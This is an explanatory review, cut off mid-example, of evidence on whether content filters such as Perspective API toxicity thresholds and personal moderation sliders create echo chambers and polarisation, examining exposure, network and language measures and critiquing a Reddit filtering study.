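# Do platform content filters create echo chambers and polarisation? The evidence from word use, observation and experiments

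## What are content filters, filter bubbles, echo chambers and polarisation?

A content filter is any rule, person or program that removes or hides posts a user would otherwise see. Social media platforms use filters against spam, abuse and illegal material, volunteer moderators use them to keep their forums civil, and many platforms now let each user adjust their own filter. Critics fear that a filter that removes rude posts may also remove opinions, so that people hear mostly their own side and political camps move further apart in their views.

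Gürkan, Almarzouq and Murugaraj (2023), in *Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes*, illustrate what a filter does with a thread of three comments about COVID-19 vaccines. The first comment calls vaccinated people "beefheaded" and links to some recent studies. The second finds that this makes sense and wonders why nobody talks about it. The third tells people to stop sharing low-quality studies. A user with a loose toxicity setting sees all of this. A user with a strict setting sees a deletion notice, followed by an agreement and a complaint with nothing for either to refer to. (The paper's column headings have the two views the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

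The strict user no longer sees the insult, but also misses the claim and the link, which somebody might have wanted to argue with. They can still see one supporter and one critic, so they have lost a comment but neither side of the dispute. If the platform had deleted the comment for everyone, both users would at least be missing the same information. Gürkan and colleagues call the difference between what the two users lose "asymmetric information loss".

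### Four ways to filter a post

*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies filters by who operates them and whose view they change. When a platform removes a post, it disappears for every user. Usually, automated filters first remove blatant cases across the site, such as spam or child sexual abuse material, and moderators review what is left.

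Volunteer moderators oversee only part of a platform, such as a subreddit, one of the topic forums that make up Reddit. When they remove a post, it disappears for everyone who visits that forum, though its author may still try posting it in another.

Personal moderation changes only the view of the person who sets it up. Some of its tools block or mute accounts. Others filter posts by their content, using on/off toggles, lists of blocked words, or sliders with three to five levels. Jhaver and colleagues built a mock feed of 30 comments, 20 of them toxic to varying degrees, and interviewed 24 social media users as they tried the controls. Moving the slider up one level replaced the five most toxic comments with harmless ones, while turning on the toggle replaced all 20. Many interviewees did not want to filter that heavily because they were afraid of missing relevant posts and wanted to hear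 other people out, even when the content might offend them. These tools can narrow someone's view a great deal, but they will do little if that person chooses a lenient setting.

The platform's default applies to users who don't change their settings. When Instagram introduced a control for "sensitive" recommendations in July 2021, users could allow such content, limit it or limit it even more, and "limit" was the default. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, points out that this revealed Instagram was already limiting such content for everyone. Word lists are a hybrid case when creators set them for the comments under their own posts, because the lists delete comments for all viewers.

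Gillespie writes mainly about demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but ranks it lower in feeds or stops recommending it. Facebook and Instagram announced such a policy in May 2018, and YouTube in January 2019, for "borderline" content that comes close to breaking the rules. YouTube later reported that Americans spent 70% less time on average watching borderline content recommended from outside their subscriptions. Outsiders can hardly check this figure, because YouTube decides what counts as borderline. Reddit's "quarantine" similarly keeps a subreddit's posts off the front page and out of search results for anyone who has not subscribed.

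Demotion is a form of filtering because a post that nobody scrolls down to is, in practice, hidden. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, also lists demotion alongside removal in its definition of content moderation. But demotion leaves no deletion notice, so it is hard for users to spot and for researchers to count.

### How a program scores a comment

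Perspective API has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity. It is a service that other software can call, and the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered it free since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. People label many comments, and a model learns from the labels to give new text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that a reader is more likely to find the text toxic. Whoever runs the filter picks a threshold, and the filter removes posts that score above it, so a lower threshold removes more. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for comment sections that rejects anything above 0.8 unless the site's owner changes the number.

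*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that the service scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score whether friends are teasing each other or a stranger is attacking someone. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any ordinary forum. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight readers in ten would object. In Jigsaw's early tests, the service rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and other researchers found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. When researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, the number of texts above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. If a study removes everything scoring above 0.7, the texts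 it removes therefore depend on the language and on the year they were scored.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Its successors are mostly classifiers built on language models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma check text against a written policy, so an operator can change what counts as toxic by rewriting the policy. OpenAI's moderation service instead sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, people losing Perspective are advised to use a general language model instead. Hartmann and colleagues count 50 studies of online discourse that used Perspective as their measuring tool. It is unclear how far those studies' results apply to filters that define toxicity differently.

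### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "echo chamber" to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and "filter bubble" to the activist Eli Pariser, neither of whom was writing about moderators.

Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001) is about readers who choose for themselves what to read. Sunstein's essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, describes services then available, including a website where users assembled a personal newscast by ticking topics. The end point is the "Daily Me", a phrase Sunstein takes from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a news package in which the reader has chosen every component in advance. *Republic.com 2.0* (2007) describes an echo chamber as a place where people avoid the news and opinions they do not want to hear. The term is now used a little more loosely, usually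 for a setting where people mostly meet views like their own and few opposing ones.

Sunstein objects because he thinks citizens should come across material they would not have chosen and should have many experiences in common. Without shared experiences, people find it hard to solve shared problems or even to understand one another. The essay also describes how like-minded company leads to extreme opinion, which psychologists call group polarisation. After a discussion, members of a group tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. People who think taxes are too high, for instance, come away thinking that large and immediate cuts are an extremely good idea. One explanation is that such a group produces many arguments for its own side and few for the other. Another is that members want to look good to each other and shift towards whatever view dominates. Both explanations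 concern people who talk among themselves, which is a much stronger condition than scrolling past a somewhat reduced set of comments. Sunstein expects the effect to be strongest where members think of themselves as a group with a shared identity.

Pariser attributed the choice of what people see online to algorithms rather than to readers. *The Impact of the Filter Bubble* (Gottron and Schwagereit, 2016) describes his filter bubble as the "personal, unique universe of online information" in which a user lives. Pariser's best-known illustration was a test in which friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the revolution and another's had none, though neither had asked for this filtering.

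Writers have since blurred the two ideas. In a later talk or essay, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein says that people no longer need to build a Daily Me, because others can build one for them from what similar people liked. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both ideas. The distinction is still useful because a filter bubble is a range of content narrowed by personalised selection, while an echo chamber can form in other ways, such as through a person's choice of friends.

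In both cases the selection follows the user's interests or opinions, whereas a toxicity filter selects by tone. Suppose a thread has 60 comments in favour of a policy and 40 against, and a filter removes the ten rudest. If rudeness is spread evenly, 54 and 36 remain, and the balance is unchanged. If all ten come from opponents, 60 and 30 remain, and the opponents' share falls from 40% to 33%. A toxicity filter can therefore shift the balance of opinion, but only if one side is ruder or the classifier mistakes one side's vocabulary for abuse.

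Personal moderation is closest to what Sunstein had in mind, because users set it themselves and two people can end up with no common text to discuss. When a platform removes content for everyone, all users still see the same, shorter text.

### Polarisation and its measures

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of polarisation. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues. If one party's supporters average 2 on a seven-point scale of support for a tax and the other party's average 5, the distance is 3. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Surveys usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The two kinds can change independently,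 since people may come to dislike their opponents more without disagreeing with them more.

Researchers often report effects on such scales in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around the average. If the thermometer gaps in a sample have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile.

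Other studies measure text instead of asking people questions. A common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that places a text in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. Researchers can compare the embeddings of a full thread and its filtered version to measure how much the content has changed. Embeddings capture broad meaning but are a poor guide to stance, because comments for and against a policy may lie close together just because they share a topic.

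An observational study records what happens without intervening, so it has trouble showing whether filters cause polarisation. If it found that people with strict filters were more polarised, the filters might be responsible, or people who already disliked the other side might be more likely to choose strict filters. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning filters at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. But experiments tend to be short and to alter the feeds of scattered individuals, so they can miss effects that work slowly or through changes in what a whole community writes.

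### The claim in four links

The charge against content filters can now be spelled out:

1. A filter removes or hides posts.
2. Readers therefore meet fewer views.
3. People therefore express fewer views.
4. Attitudes therefore polarise.

Each link in this chain of reasoning can fail on its own, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A filter may delete a tenth of a forum's comments while readers still meet all the same views, because other people made the same points politely. Readers may meet fewer views and still write as they always did. People whose posts are deleted may rephrase and try again, or people who had avoided a hostile thread may join in, which would widen the range of views expressed. And people may read a one-sided feed for months without feeling any colder towards the other party. The second link could even hold while the fourth has the opposite effect. If people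 dislike their opponents because of their insults, hiding those insults could narrow what people read while lowering affective polarisation.

Only a measure of attitudes can establish the last link, polarisation. Gürkan and colleagues connect content filters to polarisation without one, inferring polarisation from changes in a forum's most frequent words. After reviewing 129 studies, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues list the causal links between echo chambers, fragmentation and polarisation among the topics that researchers have yet to investigate properly.

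## How are echo chambers measured, and how common do they look?

Most research on echo chambers is about friendships, feeds and search engines rather than content filters, but any claim about filters has to rely on the same measures, which fall into three groups.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The sources or posts that people see, sometimes with a political leaning for each | How varied they are, or how many come from the other side |
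| Networks | Who follows, replies to or shares whom, usually with each person's leaning | How far people deal mainly with their own side |
| Language | Texts by members of different groups | How different the groups' words are |

Exposure measures test the second link in the chain, that readers see fewer views. Language measures come closer to testing the third, that people express fewer views. Researchers usually use network measures as a proxy for exposure, assuming that people read what their contacts post.

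### Exposure: how varied is what people see?

Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, used a record of web traffic leaving Indiana University between October 2006 and May 2010, from a population of over 100,000 people. After they removed automated traffic, 106 million clicks remained from a search engine, social media site or email service to another website. They examined whether the clicks from each starting point went to many sites or were concentrated on a few.

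Their measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is a site's share of clicks and the sum runs over all sites. Entropy is highest when every site gets an equal share, and zero when one site gets all the clicks. With four sites and logarithms to base 2, equal shares give an entropy of 2. If one site gets 97% of the clicks and the other three get 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.24.

Entropy also tends to rise with the number of clicks, because a larger sample includes more of the rarely visited sites. Search and social media produced very different amounts of traffic, so Nikolov and colleagues drew equal-sized samples of 50,000 clicks a month for all sites and 1,000 a month for a list of nearly 3,500 news sites. In both cases, people reached a significantly narrower range of sites from social media than from search, and the gap hardly changed over three and a half years. Email also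 led to a wider range than social media did, and the difference was clearer for news than for sites in general.

These clicks were anonymous, so the result describes the population as a whole, not individual users. If a thousand people each read a different site, the group would look very diverse even though each person saw only one site. To check whether group diversity reflects individual diversity, Nikolov and colleagues used AOL search logs and links posted on Twitter, where they could tell users apart. The two measures correlated strongly in both datasets. This makes it plausible that individuals on social media also saw a narrower range, but the evidence is indirect. The Twitter analysis also assumes that users read the pages they linked to.

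A bigger problem is that entropy ignores politics. Someone who reads ten newspapers that all back the same party scores higher than someone who reads a single newspaper with columnists from every side. Other studies therefore assign each source a political leaning and compare what people see with some baseline. Nikolov and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which users' friendships, the feed algorithm and their own choices together cut exposure to ideologically challenging news by more than 25% for conservatives and close to 50% for liberals, compared with a random selection of news. Few people get a random selection from any source, so it's hard to tell from these figures whether a Facebook feed is any narrower than a newspaper subscription.

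### Networks: who deals with whom?

Network studies measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The best-known comparison of platforms, *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021), covers more than a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform that presents itself as a defender of free speech.

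Cinelli and colleagues first gave each user a leaning score between −1 and +1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, this was the average leaning of the news outlets the user had linked to, as rated by the fact-checking organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. For the vaccine debate on Facebook, they averaged each user's likes, counting a like on an anti-vaccine page's post as +1 and a like on a pro-vaccine page's post as −1. A user with three anti-vaccine likes and one pro-vaccine like would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

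They then linked users who had interacted, and compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of their neighbours in the network. They also simulated a message spreading from user to user, like an infection, and averaged the leanings of everyone it reached.

On Facebook (for vaccines) and Twitter (for abortion), users' leanings closely matched those of their network neighbours, and simulated messages mostly reached people who already agreed. By contrast, Reddit's politics forum and Gab each had only one cluster, on the left for Reddit and on the right for Gab, and a simulated message reached much the same audience whoever started it.

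Cinelli and colleagues say this could mean either that Reddit and Gab have no echo chambers or that each dataset shows the inside of a single one. The answer depends partly on the definition. An earlier version of the paper, *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020), defined an echo chamber as a group that shares an opinion in opposition to other groups, and its abstract concluded that Reddit and Gab had no clear-cut echo chambers. The published version also counts a single cluster at an extreme as polarisation. For Gab, the second reading seems much more natural, because the data included almost no left-leaning users and most people would call a place with almost no opponents an echo chamber.

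The Reddit results depend a lot on how the researchers drew the boundaries, because they analysed three subreddits separately. One of these was the_donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. If left-wingers talk in one subreddit and right-wingers in another, a map of either forum will show a single camp, however separate the two are. The researchers classified the leaning of only 13% to 20% of users on Reddit and Gab, compared with at least 90% on Twitter and Facebook. A connection was a follow on Twitter, a comment under the same post on Facebook, and a reply on Reddit. People tend to follow accounts they like but often reply to people they disagree with, so a reply network will probably look more mixed than a follower network, even with the same users.

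Cinelli and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feed, which users can adjust on Reddit but not on Facebook or Twitter. They may be right, but the four platforms differ in so many ways that comparing them is weak evidence for this explanation. Facebook also looked more segregated than Reddit when they compared only news consumption, which holds the topic constant. But the Facebook data cover six years from 2010, while the Reddit data cover one year from 2017.

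Li and Chen (2026), in *Who Talks to Whom*, criticise these mismatches and remove several of them. They collected posts from 30 May to 30 June 2024 that mentioned Biden or Trump on Bluesky, Truth Social and the main server of Mastodon, and mapped who replied to whom. A language model rated the posts on a left-right political scale. In the largest communities on Truth Social, which Trump launched after mainstream platforms had banned him, nearly everyone leaned right. Users on Bluesky clustered around the centre, and those on Mastodon spread across the spectrum.

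The ratings are somewhat unreliable. Two human raters agreed with each other more than either agreed with the model, which often assigned a leaning where the humans saw too little evidence to judge. The model also placed Mastodon slightly to the right overall, which is odd because Li and Chen themselves say the platform took in centrist and left-leaning people who had left Twitter. Such errors are probably too small to explain the contrast with Truth Social.

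Li and Chen also report modularity, a standard score for how sharply a network divides into groups. It was about 0.25 on Mastodon, 0.21 on Bluesky and only 0.06 on Truth Social. Truth Social's score was low because most users belonged to one dense crowd around Trump and a few other prominent accounts. Modularity measures divisions within a platform, so it will miss an echo chamber that fills the whole platform. The same problem arises with Gab.

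### Language: do groups use different words?

The most careful measure of language comes from speech in the US Congress rather than social media. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) estimates how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single two-word phrase. The observer initially thinks either party is equally likely, and knows how often each party uses each phrase.

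Suppose a phrase makes up a share r of what Republicans say and a share d of what Democrats say. On hearing it, the observer believes with probability b = r/(r + d) that the speaker is a Republican. The partisanship of speech is the probability that the observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

partisanship = ½ Σ r·b + ½ Σ d·(1 − b)

The sums run over all phrases. A value of 0.5 means that you can tell nothing about a speaker's party from the phrases they use, and a value of 1 means that you can always tell which party they belong to. Suppose politicians had only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", for a tax on inheritances. If Republicans chose "death tax" 90% of the time and Democrats 10%, partisanship would be 0.82. If Republicans chose it 60% of the time and Democrats 40%, partisanship would be 0.52, only slightly better than guessing at random.

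Using observed shares in place of the unknown true ones overstates division when there are many phrases and little speech. If one Republican and one Democrat each say a single phrase, picked at random from the same list of a thousand, they will almost certainly pick different phrases. One phrase will be purely Republican in the record and the other purely Democratic, so the estimate will be 1, although the true value is 0.5. More speech reduces the error, but political vocabulary is very large. Gentzkow and colleagues had 508,352 phrases from 7,732 speakers, and a significant bias remained even when they removed 99% of the phrases.

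The researchers exposed the bias by assigning speakers to parties at random and recalculating partisanship, which should have given 0.5. The naive estimate was far higher, and it rose and fell over the decades much as it did with the real parties. Most of the apparent change over time was therefore an artefact of how much speech there was in each period.

One of their remedies is to judge each speaker's phrases by the party associations found among all the other speakers, so that a personal quirk can't count as evidence of that speaker's party. They prefer a statistical model that penalises every party difference it includes, so that it keeps only differences with good support in the data.

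With this correction, someone who heard a one-minute speech had a 54% chance of guessing the speaker's party in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Under the naive method, speech looks no more partisan now than in the past. Gentzkow and colleagues found that the rise came mainly from the parties using different words for the same topics, and less from their choosing different topics.

Content filters introduce this bias because they leave less text to compare. Two groups will look further apart by chance when fewer of their posts remain. Measures of shared vocabulary such as the Jaccard index, which compares lists of words, also depend on the amount of text. A change in word use after filtering is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers know how much word use would have changed if they had removed the same number of posts at random.

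Even an unbiased measure of language may be a poor guide to opinions. Party differences in congressional votes shrank from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and have grown since. But party differences in speech were small and nearly constant until the early 1990s, when they rose sharply, so the speeches don't reflect a century of large changes in how far the parties disagreed when they voted.

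*Words are the Window to the Soul* (Del Tredici and Fernández, 2020) tested whether Twitter users write more like their contacts than like strangers. The researchers built two profiles of each user, one from the topics in their earlier tweets and one from their self-description. They connected users who had retweeted one another, then compared the profiles of people one to seven steps apart in the network. Similarity fell with distance, with the biggest drop within the first three steps.

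Del Tredici and Fernández take this as evidence of an echo chamber effect. But their profiles record topics, such as religion or family, and are as poor a guide to stance as embeddings. The tweet profiles showed the same pattern in a second dataset, which covered people who had shared entertainment news. A common interest in celebrities seems a more likely explanation there than shared beliefs. The effect was no stronger among people who had spread fake news than among people who had spread real news.

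*Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (Cirulli, Desiderio and colleagues, 2025) applies network and language measures to the same forums. The data cover 120 million comments by 1.9 million users in 498 political subreddits from 2013 to 2017. The paper's polarisation index is the share of a community's commenters who are mainly active in that community. If 1,000 people comment in a group of conservative subreddits and 600 of them are mainly active there, the index is 0.6.

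Overall, this index fell between 2013 and 2017, though Democratic and Conservative groups remained polarised, and it rose nearly sixfold in subreddits that Reddit banned. A falling index means that people moved more between communities. It doesn't measure ideological or affective polarisation, since people can visit the other side's forum just to insult its members. Comments between Democratic and Conservative users became more common as the 2016 election approached, but other users gave them lower scores than comments within each side, which suggests that some of these visits were poorly received.

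Cirulli and colleagues compared the words and short phrases used in each subreddit, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Over the years, word use became more similar among subreddits in the same ideological group, as one would expect in an echo chamber. But it also became more similar between Democratic and Conservative subreddits. On a scale from 0 (identical word use) to 1 (nothing in common), the distance between them fell from 0.8 to 0.7 during the election cycle, probably because everybody was discussing the same election. The two sides' commenters and news sources moved apart over the same period, but a researcher who looked only at word counts would have missed this and concluded that the two sides were coming together.

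### How common do echo chambers look?

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues started their systematic review with 1,706 search results and kept 129 studies. Of these, 76 support the existence of echo chambers on social media, 27 have mixed results and 26 find little or no support.

That 59% majority is a share of studies, so it can't be used to estimate how common echo chambers are. Researchers did not choose their cases at random. They mostly studied Twitter and Facebook, where data used to be easy to get, and often focused on events such as elections, when people are especially likely to divide into camps. Only seven studies used such data to compare platforms. Hartmann and colleagues also think it plausible that negative results are harder to publish.

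The results vary with the method. In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed digital traces such as follows, likes and posts, usually as a network. These studies often find echo chambers, and so do studies that define an echo chamber as homophily. Studies of the content people are exposed to, and surveys that ask about everything people read and watch, tend not to find them. Both sets of findings can be right, because someone may retweet only their own party and still watch the evening news, read a local paper and have lunch with colleagues who vote differently. A study of retweets would place this person in an echo chamber, but a survey of everything they read and watch would not.

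Depending on the definition used, estimates of the share of users in echo chambers can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) examines the Italian debate on Covid-19 vaccination and puts the share at just under 0.35%. Cirulli and colleagues put it at between 40% and 60% on political Reddit. Both studies compare the observed patterns with those in randomised networks and keep only what chance is unlikely to produce, so carelessness does not explain the gap.

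The Italian study identifies users who interact with people of similar opinions and refer to the same news. Cirulli and colleagues look for groups of subreddits that share many commenters and link to the same news sites. Their definition applies to forums, so it can include a user who has never shared a news link. When they split the groups into smaller ones and kept only statistically significant overlaps, the share of users in echo chambers fell to about 20% in 2013–14, 36% in 2015, 28% in 2016 and 34% in 2017. Reddit and Italian Twitter may also differ, but measuring how much of the gap is due to the platforms would require applying one definition to both.

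The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members have learned to distrust and discredit anyone outside it. Measures of exposure would miss such a group, because its members could read opposing views and dismiss them all. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this distrust, and Hartmann and colleagues found the idea almost absent from the 129 studies.

The studies also rarely examine how content moderation relates to echo chambers, because platforms restrict access to data on what they delete. So even among the studies that find echo chambers, few offer evidence that a filter contributed to them.

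### Why these measures do not identify a cause

Two clusters of people on opposite sides of the gun control debate would look the same on a network map however they formed. The people in each cluster may have persuaded one another, they may have agreed beforehand and sought each other out, or moderators may have driven the dissenters away. The second explanation is the obvious one for Truth Social, which attracted Trump's supporters from the start and would probably lean heavily to the right even if it had never removed a post.

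Exposure and language measures both have difficulty separating one influence from another. Nikolov and colleagues could not separate the influence of people's friends from that of the algorithms that fill their feeds. Gentzkow and colleagues had to adjust for speakers' state and region, because regional habits of speech otherwise look like party differences. On social media, researchers often don't know a user's home, age or job, any of which may affect both who people associate with and the words they use.

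*Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) reports simulations in which people's immediate surroundings become like-minded well before society as a whole polarises. If real networks behave this way, a study could find many echo chambers in a society that has not yet polarised. Knowing which came first would help a little in identifying the cause but would not settle it, since a dispute outside the platform could first make people choose new company and later harden their opinions.

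Nearly a third of the studies in the review link echo chambers to polarisation, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Hartmann and colleagues also describe work suggesting the reverse, that people's existing polarisation shapes how they use social media. Randomised experiments, such as those on like-minded content, can test whether feeds influence attitudes.

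## Does filtering toxic comments change the words a community uses most?

If a filter narrows what people read, the words they see might reflect that. Gottron and Schwagereit tested this idea in a computer simulation. Gürkan and colleagues later ran real Reddit threads through a toxicity filter and compared the most common words before and after. They concluded that personal moderation could create echo chambers and so increase polarisation. But the words changed markedly only at settings strict enough to delete much of the ordinary conversation, and even then it is unclear how much of the change is related to toxicity.

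### A simulated community

In *The Impact of the Filter Bubble*, Gottron and Schwagereit found no existing measure of filter bubbles, so they proposed three signs that someone is in one: the person hears from fewer of their friends, sees fewer different words, or receives messages mostly about their main interests. The researchers looked for these signs in a simulated social network of 10,000 users.

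Each simulated user had at least five friends and a random mix of interests from a list of 100 topics. A topic was a set of words that tend to occur together, drawn from an artificial vocabulary of 10,000 words. In each round, users wrote ten-word messages, picking each word from one of their topics, and sent them to all their friends. A filter ranked the messages each user received and showed the top 20. The user marked some of these as relevant, and the filter used this feedback to rank the next round's messages.

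One version of the filter ranked messages by content. It estimated how likely each word was to interest the user:

score = (c + k) / (c + n + 2k)

Among the messages containing the word, c is the number the user had marked as relevant and n is the number they had seen but not marked. The constant k gives any new word a score of one half. With k = 1, a word from eight relevant messages and two irrelevant ones would score 9/12, or 0.75. The filter then multiplied the scores of all the words in a message. The other version applied the same formula to authors, so it promoted messages from friends whose earlier messages the user had liked.

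Gottron and Schwagereit ran each version under 441 different assumptions about how often users mark messages as relevant. Among the best-connected users, filtering by author narrowed the vocabulary more than filtering by content did, even though only the content filter selects messages by their words. This is probably because a few favourite authors write about the same few topics, while the content filter picks messages from many people, who also use words from their other interests. The author filter also reduced the number of friends these users heard from more than the content filter did.

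This comparison is fair because both filters showed the same number of messages. The number of different words shown is much less informative on its own. Twenty messages of ten words contain at most 200 different words, or 2% of the vocabulary, so even a filter that picked messages at random would seem to put everyone in a bubble. Gottron and Schwagereit acknowledge in a footnote that so few messages can cover only a small part of the vocabulary.

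Font-Clos, Boleda and Corral (2013) note in *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law* that word statistics depend on text length, and that many people see this as a severe limitation of quantitative linguistics. A longer text normally contains more distinct words, so counting them can show which of two texts is more varied only if both are about the same length.

The filter hid few messages from many of the simulated users. Users wrote about 2.4 messages per round on average, so someone with five friends would typically receive about 12, well below the limit of 20. Well-connected users received far more than 20. With the content filter, messages about their main interests made up as much as 87% of what they saw, compared with at most 73% across the whole community.

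The simulation can't show whether a filter hides opposing views, because its users have interests but no opinions. A user whose vocabulary shrinks may just be getting more messages about one topic, such as gardening. Users' interests also never change, so the filter affects what they read but not what they write. Neither version accounts for rudeness.

### Two Reddit forums behind a toxicity filter

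Gürkan and colleagues filtered real Reddit comments by tone. They took the 50 most discussed posts between June 2022 and January 2023 from each of two subreddits, r/mentalhealth and r/politicaldiscussion. The r/mentalhealth posts had 12,737 comments in total, with 199 to 520 per thread. The r/politicaldiscussion posts had 13,658, with 75 to 1,374 per thread.

Gürkan and colleagues chose these forums because they expected the users to differ in how much toxicity they tolerate, and the political forum to be more toxic. But Perspective API gave the forums similar mean scores, 0.22 for r/mentalhealth and 0.24 for r/politicaldiscussion. They suggest that strict moderation may have kept the political forum civil. If so, volunteer moderators had already deleted some of the worst comments before the study applied its simulated filter.

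The researchers then varied the toxicity threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. At each value they removed every comment that scored above it, and treated the remaining comments as what a user with that level of tolerance would see. They compared these comments with the full thread in two ways.

The first comparison used embeddings from RoBERTa, a language model. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the filtered and full threads. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. A lower similarity means the user has lost more information, and this is how the researchers measured asymmetric information loss.

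Losses grew as the threshold fell. They were largest for users whose threshold was below the average toxicity of the forum's comments, particularly in r/mentalhealth. Gürkan and colleagues think losses were larger in r/mentalhealth because people go there to exchange information, though they did not test this explanation.

A given loss is hard to interpret. A loss of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the arguments have disappeared, because an embedding doesn't count arguments. Other measures based on cosine similarity barely change when toxic content is removed. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, found that the average similarity between tweets stayed virtually the same when they removed toxic ones. This is because moderation removes only a small share of tweets, so the remaining ones dominate the average, and because the embeddings of quite different texts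 have a lot in common anyway.

For the second comparison, Gürkan and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent words before and after filtering and measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index. Before counting, they removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and") and reduced the rest to their base forms, so "vaccines" and "vaccine" counted as the same word.

The lists changed markedly only when the threshold fell below about 0.1. Plotting the overlap against the first measure, information loss, showed a similar pattern, with filtering having little effect on the lists until the loss exceeded about 0.8. Gürkan and colleagues infer that low thresholds may substantially narrow the range of views people express, which can turn a community into an echo chamber and polarise it.

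### How strict is a threshold of 0.1?

A threshold of 0.1 is far below the settings in ordinary use. The Coral add-on defaults to 0.8, which Habibi and colleagues also describe as commonly used. That threshold removed about 3% of the political tweets in their sample. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor in which a filter hid posts scoring 0.70 or more. Users without the filter saw only about one such post in 1,700.

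In the two Reddit forums, by contrast, a threshold of 0.1 is less than half the average score. Gürkan and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.20 for r/mentalhealth and 0.16 for r/politicaldiscussion. With these means and standard deviations, at least about a quarter of comments in r/mentalhealth and two-fifths in r/politicaldiscussion must score above 0.1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The true shares are probably much higher. If the scores follow a log-normal curve, a common shape with a long tail of high values, the filter would delete about 74% of comments in r/mentalhealth and 87% in r/politicaldiscussion.

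At that point the filter mostly deletes comments that nobody would call toxic. A reader using such a setting would certainly miss a lot, but that would be obvious without a list of common words.

The most common words in both forums stayed much the same as the threshold dropped from 0.99 to about 0.1. This range includes all the thresholds just mentioned. It's unclear whether it includes every personal setting, because platforms don't usually publish the score behind each level of a slider. Gürkan and colleagues did not match their thresholds to the levels of any real slider, so the strictest level on some platform might delete enough comments to change the most common words.

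### What the overlap between two lists means

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear on both lists by the number of distinct words across both. If two lists of 100 words share s words, they contain 200 − s distinct words, so the index is s / (200 − s).

| Words on both lists | Distinct words in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 105 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.33 |

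The index therefore falls faster than the overlap. An index of 0.67 means that a fifth of the words have gone, not a third, and an index of 0.33 means that half of the original list remains.

More importantly, the index can't show whether a vocabulary has shrunk. Each list is limited to the 100 most common words, so both have the same length unless filtering leaves fewer than 100 distinct words. When a word drops off the list, another takes its place. The index would be the same whether the new list came from a more varied discussion, a less varied one or one that was just as varied. Measuring a change in vocabulary size would require counting the distinct words in equal amounts of text.

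It also matters which words on the list change. If a filter pushes 20 words off it, they might be swear words and insults, which the filter was meant to remove. They might instead be words that one side uses to make its case, which would be much more worrying. Gürkan and colleagues report the index but not the words, so we can't tell from their results which kind changed.

The index also gives every word the same weight, so losing the most common word in the thread counts as much as losing the hundredth, although a reader would notice the first loss far more. Words near the bottom of the list are also the most likely to drop out by chance.

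### How much would the list change by chance?

A strict filter leaves much less text, which introduces the small-sample bias that Gentzkow and colleagues found when studying congressional speech. Some words can drop off the list of most-used words by chance. In their study of 5 million tweets, Habibi and colleagues checked for such effects by also deleting, at random, as many tweets as the filter removed. Gürkan and colleagues made no such comparison.

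A worked example shows how large the effect could be. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common word appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one, so the second appears about half as often and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

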